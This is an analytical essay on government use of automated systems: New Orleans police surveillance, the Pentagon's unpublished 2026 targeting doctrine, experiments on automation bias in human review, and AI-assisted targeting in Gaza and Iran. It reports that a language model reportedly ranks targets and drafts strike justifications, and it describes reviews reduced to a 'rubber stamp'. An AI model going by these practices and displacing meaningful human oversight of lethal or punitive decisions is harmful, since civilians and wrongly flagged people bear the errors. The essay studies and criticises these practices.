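A mayor could easily find this reasonable, since residents were dying, a company was offering expensive software for free, and human analysts still reviewed the results. In return, Palantir gained access to city data for training its software, and it cited its New Orleans results when it tried, unsuccessfully, to sell a similar package to Chicago's police for $3 million. Ronal Serpas, the police chief when the deal began, later said that the council and the public should have known about it. Type Investigations' *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir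 Predictive Policing Program* (2018) reports that the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement two weeks after the investigation appeared. The last extension had been due to expire that February, so publicity may not have been the only reason.

### New uses for old systems

When officials find a new use for a database, the council that approved it for its original purpose seldom gets to vote again. Officials consider reuse reasonable because the state already holds the data and ignoring the data seems wasteful. Corsaro and a colleague had helped the New Orleans police design a gang database, and neither knew that Palantir's forecasts drew on it. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly used tax records as evidence of welfare debts.

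A system adopted for one purpose can later be used for a very different one. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems from six countries, including Sfera, which the Moscow metro introduced so that passengers could pay with their faces. By 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, a use that passengers had not agreed to when they welcomed it as a faster way to pay.

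Police can also use a system that another agency owns. In 2020, New Orleans detectives were sending pictures to the Louisiana State Police, which ran facial recognition searches for them, and their department also had access through the FBI. The city nevertheless told the ACLU of Louisiana that November that its police department "does not employ facial recognition software". The superintendent at the time, Shaun Ferguson, said he had not known about the use of facial recognition and that the department had no policy on it, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* (2020). In December the council voted six to one to ban facial recognition, after removing from the draft a process for approving every surveillance tool the city used.

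### Emergencies and live face recognition

In emergencies, governments shorten or skip the stage at which an elected body hears evidence and objections. Officials can reasonably say that people will be hurt while the hearings go on. Sania and colleagues report that a security crisis was an important factor in three of the six systems they studied. But an emergency does not always prevent a public decision. During a surge in violent crime in July 2022, the New Orleans council voted 4–2 to let the police request face recognition in investigations of violent crime (POLICE Magazine, 2022). The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the council voted 6–0 two weeks later to add restrictions, but did not require a judge's approval.

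The rules allowed officers to search for a particular suspect but not to use the technology as a general "surveillance tool". Officers had to send a still image to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The department also had to report its searches to the council. Investigators complained that this was slow. According to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), the official process had helped produce an arrest in only one case since October 2022.

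The police already had a faster way to get face recognition matches. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, runs Project NOLA, a private non-profit organisation with access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars and other buildings. He used an $87,000 bequest to buy cameras that recognise faces from about 700 feet away, and about 200 were eventually in operation. They compared passers-by with a watch list, and when the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. Project NOLA claimed that its cameras had played a role in at least 34 arrests since early 2023. Nobody can verify that figure or say how many matches were wrong, because the city kept no data. The department's mandatory reports to the council included none of these cases, and most of the arrest reports that the Post examined did not mention face recognition.

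Project NOLA had no contract with the city and charged it nothing, so once again the council had no purchase to refuse. Some officials argued that the police were not using face recognition, only receiving tips. Williams, who had become district attorney, compared Lagarde to a "Miss Johnson" who looks out of her window and sees a crime. The comparison is weak because officers often approached Lagarde themselves. In one case, a detective looking for a phone thief sent him still images. Lagarde's software suggested a name, and the cameras later found the man in the French Quarter. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor, who calls the arrangement a possible "shell game" that avoids the legal limits on police. Lagarde replies that the people who host his cameras can unplug them at any time, but the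 people who walk past the cameras have no such control.

Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, paused the alerts in April 2025, after a captain questioned them and two months after the Post began asking for records. She then asked the council for wider powers. She and other supporters could point to a New Year's Day attack that had killed 14 people and to a jailbreak in May. Kirkpatrick said that face recognition had identified one of the ten escaped prisoners. However, an independent report on the attack had recommended drones and threat-prediction systems but not face recognition. The council postponed the proposal several times before its sponsor withdrew it in August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

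That should have left the 2022 restrictions in force. But *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails showing that officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025. The department dismissed a complaint about this because it said such requests were not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, presumes the practice continued after November but acknowledges he has no proof.

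The tip defence also makes it harder to say who is responsible for an error. In The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026), a community worker describes how a casino's face recognition wrongly linked him to a crime and the casino passed the information to the police. He hired a lawyer and asked for an apology, but says the mayor's administration did not respond for months.

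### Secrecy and the April 2026 targeting doctrine

Legislators cannot vote against a system they have not heard of, even if they have all the powers they need to stop it. New York's comptroller did not disclose the city police's contract with Palantir, citing security, and nobody brought it to the city council. Officials argue that criminals and enemies adapt once they know what a system can do. This argument is strongest in war, and it helps explain why the Pentagon revised its rules for choosing targets without telling the public.

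In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of the US joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. The doctrine is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the public learned of the changes from a Bloomberg News report that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future describes current systems as "human in the loop" and forecasts that they will develop into "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

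The same edition warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. It also adds material on reducing harm to civilians, though it is unclear whether this draws on the war with Iran, in which a strike on a school in Minab had killed an estimated 120 children a few weeks earlier.

In reply, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. The word "critical" is also open to interpretation. If approving a strike is critical but adding a name to a target list is not, software could do much of the selecting and the quoted statement would still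 be true.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), only military bodies vote on the text of joint doctrine: the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the armed services and the National Guard Bureau. Other government departments may comment on drafts. One Joint Staff director approves the text or delegates its approval, and another signs it. The staff office that sponsors a text also decides on its release if the text is unclassified but controlled.

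Officers have good reasons to regard this as a professional matter, since planning for the future is part of their job. Doctrine guides commanders but does not authorize weapons purchases. Congress still controls the money, and a separate Pentagon directive requires reviews of autonomous weapons. The Joint Staff says the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames.

The case for withholding the whole document is weaker. The Pentagon has published earlier editions, sometimes after freedom-of-information requests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is still available in its public reading room, but the September 2024 edition is not. The Pentagon could remove operational details and publish the chapter on AI.

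The public therefore missed the chance to object while the idea was still easy to change. Other texts and training build on joint doctrine. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announced a new Air Force targeting doctrine on 1 May that incorporates changes from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, though the announcement does not specify which edition. The joint doctrine was five months old when critics warned at a Washington hearing in September that AI targeting might move faster than people could check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

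### Competition between rivals

The doctrine also refers to adversaries, and the fear of falling behind them is the hardest route to close. A government with that fear debates only how soon it should have a weapon and skips the question of whether it should have one. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports assurances from American commanders that AI will only support the steps from finding a target to striking it, but adds that China and Russia have no qualms about replacing humans.

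A simple game shows when this fear is enough to drive adoption. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to adopt an autonomous weapon or wait. Each cell gives A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B waits | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by waiting. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by adopting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both adopt and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

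If the weapon is unreliable, and hits the wrong targets or fails in battle, a state that adopts it alone gets only 2. When B waits, A now does better by waiting too, which gives it 3 instead of 2. Mutual waiting is now stable because neither state gains by adopting alone. Mutual adoption is also stable, because a state that waits while its rival adopts still gets only 1.

Which of the two happens depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B waiting. A expects 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, if it waits, and 2 if it adopts, so waiting is better when *p* is above one half. With a somewhat better weapon, A needs more trust in B to wait. If the lone adopter gets 2.5 instead of 2, *p* must be above two thirds. If the lone adopter gets more than 3, A does better by adopting, however much it trusts B.

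Reassurance therefore works only when the weapon is bad enough that each side would rather wait if the other does. With the original payoffs, A would adopt even if it were certain that B would wait. Verification could still help in that case, but only by reducing the expected gain from cheating. If inspectors catch a lone adopter with probability *q*, early enough for the other side to adopt as well, the cheat expects 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 4 − 2*q*. This is less than the 3 from waiting when *q* is above one half. Inspectors would struggle to achieve that detection rate for a weapon whose autonomy lies in its software.

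With the unreliable weapon, governments need less from verification, because each only has to convince the other that it is more likely than not to wait. They could do that by publishing their doctrine or letting observers watch tests. Honest evidence of failure also helps, because officials act on how reliable they believe the weapon is. If a supplier's test results exaggerate that reliability, officials could behave as if the original payoffs applied even when the weapon does not work. If the press reports on an unpublished doctrine that foresees complete autonomy, the rival lowers its estimate of *p*, and it cannot read the doctrine's cautions for itself.

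Unlike the players in the game, real states adopt weapons gradually, watch each other as they do it and rarely have equal payoffs. If commanders are right that their rivals will adopt anyway, *p* is close to zero and adopting is the better choice with either set of numbers. The evidence about rivals' intentions is therefore important enough for a legislature to examine, in closed session if necessary.

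### The case for acting first, and how typical these cases are

Defenders of these routes have a serious case, because some operations do depend on surprise and delay harms people who can't be identified afterwards. The slow official channel in New Orleans shows the problem with a safeguard that investigators find useless. Tim Blake, a bar owner who hosts one of the cameras, told the Post that Project NOLA would not exist "if the government had done its job".

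In New Orleans, however, secrecy did not serve that purpose. Lagarde posted some of his successful matches on Facebook, where any suspect could read about them, while the police left the same matches out of their reports to the council.

The well-known cases may also be unrepresentative, since journalists investigate hidden systems. Other governments have put the question to a vote or decided against a system. Denmark's parliament had to pass an exemption from data protection rules before the national police could buy Palantir's software. Stanley reports that Chicago and Detroit invested in technology similar to Project NOLA's but never switched it on, after realising how much opposition it would cause. Amsterdam scrapped a system for detecting welfare fraud after audits found bias. Truthout's *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* reports that on 31 August 2026 New Orleans, despite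 a budget crisis, declined to apply to a $300 million federal programme for police technology after residents objected.

To find out how common each outcome is, a researcher would need a list of all adoptions and of the systems that governments considered and rejected. Each entry would record the first operational use, any public decision before it, and whether the body that decided could have refused. The list would have to include gifts, pilots, borrowed access and private networks, which leave few procurement records. It would also need fixed definitions, and Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that autonomous weapons still lack them.

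No complete count of systems adopted without a public decision appears to exist, and nobody could compile one from public records alone, because those records would omit the systems that officials hide best. Sania and colleagues chose their six cases partly because enough documentation was available in English, so their results cannot show how often such adoption occurs. Studying a random sample of cities would be more practical than a complete count but still laborious. For The Lens' *Neighborhoods Watched*, reporters spent a year obtaining and reviewing thousands of documents to get a snapshot of the surveillance tools in New Orleans alone.

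## Human approval of machine recommendations

Once an agency has an automated system, officials usually respond to fears of mistakes by promising that a person will approve each result. The Pentagon made this promise about its targeting doctrine, and the Austrian employment service made it about its algorithm for job seekers. Human approval prevents mistakes only if the person can recognize a wrong result and reject it.

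### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software at a welfare agency flags a claimant for hiding a job, and an official must confirm the flag before the agency stops the payments. She needs information that did not come from the software. If her screen shows only the flag and the wage records behind it, she can check that the program read the records correctly, but not that the wages belong to this claimant rather than someone with the same name. She could find out by calling the employer, but she needs enough time to make the call and enough skill to know such mix-ups happen. She also needs the authority to cancel the flag herself, and she must not be penalized for using it.

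Agencies often unintentionally penalise officials for disagreeing with a system's recommendation. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. Such rules discourage careless overrides, but they also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. Fear of blame can also discourage disagreement. If an official clears a flagged claimant who turns out to be a fraud, the mistake is hers, but if she confirms a wrong flag, she can say that she followed the system. Asking for a short reason for either decision would correct part of the imbalance.

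Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, expect the human supervisor of a military system to understand it, watch it as it operates, be able to intervene and bear responsibility for the result. Responsibility is the easiest requirement to impose, since a ministry needs only a signature. But an officer who bears responsibility without understanding the system, watching it or being able to intervene is mainly there to take the blame.

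Another difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, is that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot the machine's mistakes. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is convincing when the reviewer has only the information the software used, but less so when she can find out something new. A caseworker with poor statistical judgement can still learn from one phone call that the employer has never heard of the claimant. Independent information probably matters more than any other item on the list.

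### How many flags are wrong, and how long it takes to check them

The reviewer's task also depends on how rare the thing is that the system looks for. Let *p* be the share of people who really are cases, such as claimants who have committed fraud. Let *s* be the detection rate, the share of those people whom the system flags, and let *f* be the false positive rate, the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The system then flags *sp* of the population correctly and *f*(1 − *p*) wrongly, so the share of flags that are correct is:

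*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a system with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 2 per cent false positive rate screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1 per cent are true cases. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 true cases and 19,800 of the other 990,000 people, so only about 31 per cent of its 28,800 flags are correct. A supplier could truthfully say that the system clears 98 per cent of innocent people, even though more than two thirds of the people it flags are innocent.

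The next table keeps the population and the detection rate the same and changes the other two numbers.

| True cases in the population | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |

The same software can be fairly reliable on a list of existing suspects but nearly useless when officials run it on a whole city, because true cases are much rarer there.

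Reviewing all 28,800 flags at 20 seconds each takes 160 hours, or four weeks' work for one person. At ten minutes each, it takes 4,800 hours, or 1,600 hours each for three people. Journalists reported that reviews for Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, lasted only seconds, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says those reports were probably wrong.

Reviewers would also have to be very accurate. For nine in ten of the remaining flags to be correct, they would have to reject 18,800 of the 19,800 false flags, about 95 per cent, without rejecting any correct ones. They could not catch the 1,000 true cases that the system missed, because those cases would never reach them. Such misses matter far more in child protection than in debt collection, where they matter little.

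### Experiments on deference to advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice from a machine (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Errors of commission are easier to study in experiments, because researchers can give people a wrong answer and see whether they accept it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each picture and some of the aircraft's features hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described as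 thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and participants could then keep or change their answer.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as familiarity increased. Holding other characteristics constant, the least familiar people changed their answers 19 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 29 per cent for those with a middling level of familiarity and 22 per cent for the most familiar. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

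Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to see its limits. However, they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, and a person who drops a bad guess because of good advice is not biased. The curve is therefore much better evidence of who relies on a machine than of who relies on it too much.

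In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This time they analysed wrong and right advice separately, and they looked only at the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the correct answer. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, they estimate that the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them.

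The same analysis found no difference between cadets and civilians in how often they rejected correct advice (44 and 45 per cent of trials). Those figures are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice merely confirmed the participant's first answer. A participant who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. With five easy rounds each, and AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, 702 people should produce about 1,560 trials with advice of either kind, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

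The gap between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice looks more reliable, but its cause is not yet known. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in between. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. West Point also selects its students before it trains them, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the gap.

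Both experiments may also overstate how independently reviewers judge, because every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Deference could be considerably higher in an office where officials open files that already carry a red flag, even if the staff are equally capable.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, by contrast, found no sign in two experiments on public administration in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 people, that participants deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants assessed teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence in the file, and were told that it came from one source or the other. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it predicted that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform poorly, whoever gave the advice. A third study, with 1,345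 civil servants, found neither general automation bias nor this selective pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over wrongful accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies define the problem differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. People can trust an algorithm no more than an expert and still miss most errors, if they give too much weight to both. Young civilians in the aircraft experiment behaved roughly this way, changing their answers at nearly the same rate for human and AI advice. Reviewers may accept a bad recommendation more because it is a recommendation than because it comes from a machine. Software still increases the risk in practice, since one program can give the same bad advice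 in thousands of cases.

None of these participants worked with a language model. The aircraft adviser gave a verdict of friend or enemy, whereas a language model can also give a page of fluent reasons. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now often look plausible instead of obviously wrong, and Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a model attributing an invented article to a real author. Reviewers would probably miss more errors in these conditions, but the aircraft experiments cannot show how many more.

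Better software can also make reviewers less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, reports that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Staff who have seen a system be right for a month have little reason to keep checking it. Greater accuracy is still desirable. Suppose that reviewers catch half of the 19,800 false flags in the example, leaving 9,900. If a better program produced only 4,950 false flags and the reviewers relaxed and caught only a fifth of them, 3,960 would remain. Fewer people would suffer, but nearly all of the improvement would come from the software rather than from the reviewers whom the agency presents as the safeguard.

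### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

In two accidents with semi-automated air defences, people made opposite kinds of mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft by radar and can guide missiles to them. The airliner had taken off a few minutes earlier from an airport that the Iranian military also used, and the cruiser's crew mistook it for a fighter.

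Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a code of the kind civilian aircraft use, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and transmitting a military code. The ship's large screens did not display altitude, so operators had only minutes, during a gun battle, to read it from a small display and work out for themselves whether it was rising or falling.

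During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews relied on incorrect information from their system and shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks incoming objects, classifies them and can fire missiles at them, either on an operator's command or automatically. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as a missile of the type that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's electronic request to identify itself, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made worse by the organisation's habit of defaulting to automatic settings.

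According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its Tornado inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The ministry thought that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed.

A general instruction to distrust the machine might have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had a wrong classification and no quick way to check it. It would not have helped the passengers of Flight 655, because the *Vincennes* crew had accurate information in a form that was hard to read under stress. Someone in each crew could refuse to fire, but lacked something on the welfare official's list.

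### Green's objection to requiring a human

Governments have nevertheless made human review a standard condition for using algorithms. Green sorts the 41 policies he surveyed by the role they give humans. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as the European Union's data protection regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

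Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a rule against solely automated decisions by adding an employee who clicks "approve". Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites studies in which people, including judges, overruled algorithms in the wrong cases. The policies that require meaningful input do not define it. Most call for officials to understand the system, but he reports that explanations often failed to improve people's use of predictions and sometimes made them trust incorrect predictions more.

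His larger, political objection is that a promise of human review gives the public and legislators a false sense of security, so a flawed system attracts less scrutiny than it would if everyone knew it was effectively deciding alone. The promise also moves responsibility down the hierarchy. The agency and its supplier take the credit when the software performs well, but when it performs badly they can blame an official who chose neither the software nor her caseload. Engin and colleagues likewise dispute that a human's formal presence is enough for accountability.

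Green's argument about overrides is the most original part of the critique. Policymakers want frequent overrides because they distrust an algorithm's predictions or because it leaves out something that matters. In either case, he argues, the agency should correct the flaw or stop using the algorithm. Asking staff for more overrides instead keeps a bad system in service.

This argument is persuasive about software that fails in a large share of cases, as in the example where two flags in three are wrong, but less so about software that rarely fails. No program will include every relevant fact. A caseworker may learn that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital, which no reasonable redesign would have captured. Green also does not want to leave decisions to software alone, so his two-stage procedure includes tests of human review.

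Green mentions one field study that found contrary evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) evaluated a tool that scores reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and staff there were able to override many of its errors. Call screeners have the allegation as well as the score, so they can check one against the other. Evidence from one county is limited, but it counts against the view that people can never catch a machine's errors.

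### Training, screens and forced delay

Training is the first remedy officials propose. Green reports that automation bias persisted in studies even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output, though training reduced some aspects of it. The West Point results are compatible with this, since the cadets still followed wrong advice about one time in twelve. A proper trial would randomly assign similar officials to receive training or not, then count the wrong recommendations each group accepted. Until someone runs such a trial on the system in question, an agency has little basis for treating training as a safeguard.

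Screen design seems more promising, provided that it makes people look at evidence. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, summarised by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A list of the factors behind a fraud score may therefore do harm by making the score look well founded, whereas the payslip itself would let the official discover that the name is wrong. On the *Vincennes*, a large display showing that the aircraft was climbing would have been more useful than an explanation of how Aegis tracks targets.

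Another method is to make reviewers decide before they see the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in an experiment with 199 people, alongside designs that showed the recommendation only on request or made people wait for it. Taken together, these designs led to less over-reliance than showing the recommendation with a simple explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Managers who judge a system by staff satisfaction would therefore be inclined to remove the most effective features.

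That experiment is better evidence about interrupting people's habits than about delay alone. Other evidence suggests that time helps. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, and the Tornado inquiry concluded that waiting would probably have corrected the error. But a compulsory pause is useful only if the person deciding can get more information during it. In the 2003 Tornado case, new radar data arrived every second. An official who has to look at the same flag for ten minutes, with no phone or other records, may just become more impatient.

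The same 2020 study also cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they expect to justify their decisions to others. Requiring justification may work for a judge who gives reasons in open court, but it could backfire in an office where staff have to justify only their disagreements with the machine, because agreeing would be the easiest way to avoid criticism.

Agencies could test their reviewers by adding cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services already do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Such a test would provide much of the evidence that Green says is missing, and it would cost little compared with the software. It would need to include correct recommendations too, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

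These replies weaken Green's claim that human review cannot work, but they do less to weaken his claim that it protects the people in charge. He argues that even a reliable reviewer would protect them. Much of that protection depends on who is responsible for the reviewers' working conditions. If the law held the head of an agency responsible for the share of machine errors that reviewers catch and the minutes they have for each case, responsibility for a failed review would extend to the person who set the workload.

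Proper review also limits how many flags a system can usefully produce. Air defence crews cannot wait ten minutes, but a welfare agency can, and so can an army considering an attack on a fixed target such as a building. One full-time reviewer working 1,600 hours a year can give ten minutes each to 9,600 of the 28,800 flags in the example. The agency could hire two more reviewers, or it could raise the score at which the system flags someone and miss more true cases. If it does neither, the other 19,200 people will get a hurried review or none, and officials should not tell them that a human made the decision.

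## Automated target selection in recent wars

Armies find it harder than welfare agencies to review each case properly, because delay also gives the enemy time to move. Israel, the United States, Ukraine and Russia have all used software to save time at different points between noticing a target and hitting it. The software's contribution to civilian deaths is difficult to estimate because the armies hold nearly all the evidence.

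### From sensor to strike

American officers call the steps from finding a target to attacking it the kill chain. If the target is a suspected enemy command post, someone first has to find the building in satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted calls or a database of known sites. Planners then rank it against other candidates and choose the missile, the warhead and the time of day. Lawyers check the plan, a commander approves it, and a crew carries out the attack.

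Software can be used at any of these steps. The American forces' main program is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) places Maven between the first intelligence and the later reviews, where it combines more than 150 data inputs. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles plans of attack. Claude, Anthropic's language model, reportedly works inside Maven to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

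The legal drafting could matter as much as the target ranking. A lawyer who starts from a finished justification, much like an official whose file already carries a red flag, begins the review with a suggested conclusion.

A mistake at the finding stage is also hard to catch later, because the people at each subsequent step are mostly working on a different problem. The specialist who calculates which warhead will bring down a building does not usually recheck whether it is a barracks.

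### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The software that Israel reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023 mainly found targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to bomb, and Lavender marks people. The Israeli army has acknowledged the Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day in an earlier war, whereas analysts had previously found 50 a year. A former intelligence officer called the Gospel "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation.

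Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on the system, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine shared the accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so a second newsroom examined them, but they came from the same witnesses.

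According to those officers, the army authorised wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of its 37,000 names were wrong. The true figure could be higher, because the staff checked the names against the army's own intelligence. The officers also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to suggest police and civil defence workers.

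Longreads (2024) quotes the passage on human review, in which one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, enough to make sure the target was male. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The content of the check is more worrying than its length, because checking a target's sex can reveal that the system has confused a militant with his wife, but not that it has confused him with another man of the same name.

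A third system, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a marked man came home, often to his family. The officers said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks. If that is right, a perfectly accurate Lavender would still have led to many civilian deaths, because the rules permitted them.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine every target independently. The statement about independent examination could be consistent with the officers' account, since an army can have a rule that its officers ignore. But the officers also said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, which directly contradicts the military's denial.

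There is now stronger evidence for some of the surrounding story. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed. The evidence about Lavender itself has not improved much, and Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that reviews lasted only seconds. The army could settle this by releasing its records of who approved each target, when, and on what evidence.

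### The first 24 hours in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within a day. Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time, according to a Washington Post account cited by Military Times. The published figures do not show how many of the targets Maven found, how many it only ranked, and how many had been on American lists for years.

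Attacking a thousand targets in a day means attacking one every 86 seconds on average, but planners had begun their work earlier, so some targets may have had much longer reviews. The
time spent preparing target lists is better evidence of haste. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

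According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, says that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Nothing in the public record contradicts him, but his statement leaves open how much those people could find out about each target before they approved it.

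### The school in Minab

On that first day two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to the UN fact-finding mission's report, summarised in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission's experts concluded the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile meant for the naval base next door.

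The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite picture from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but no one corrected the database.

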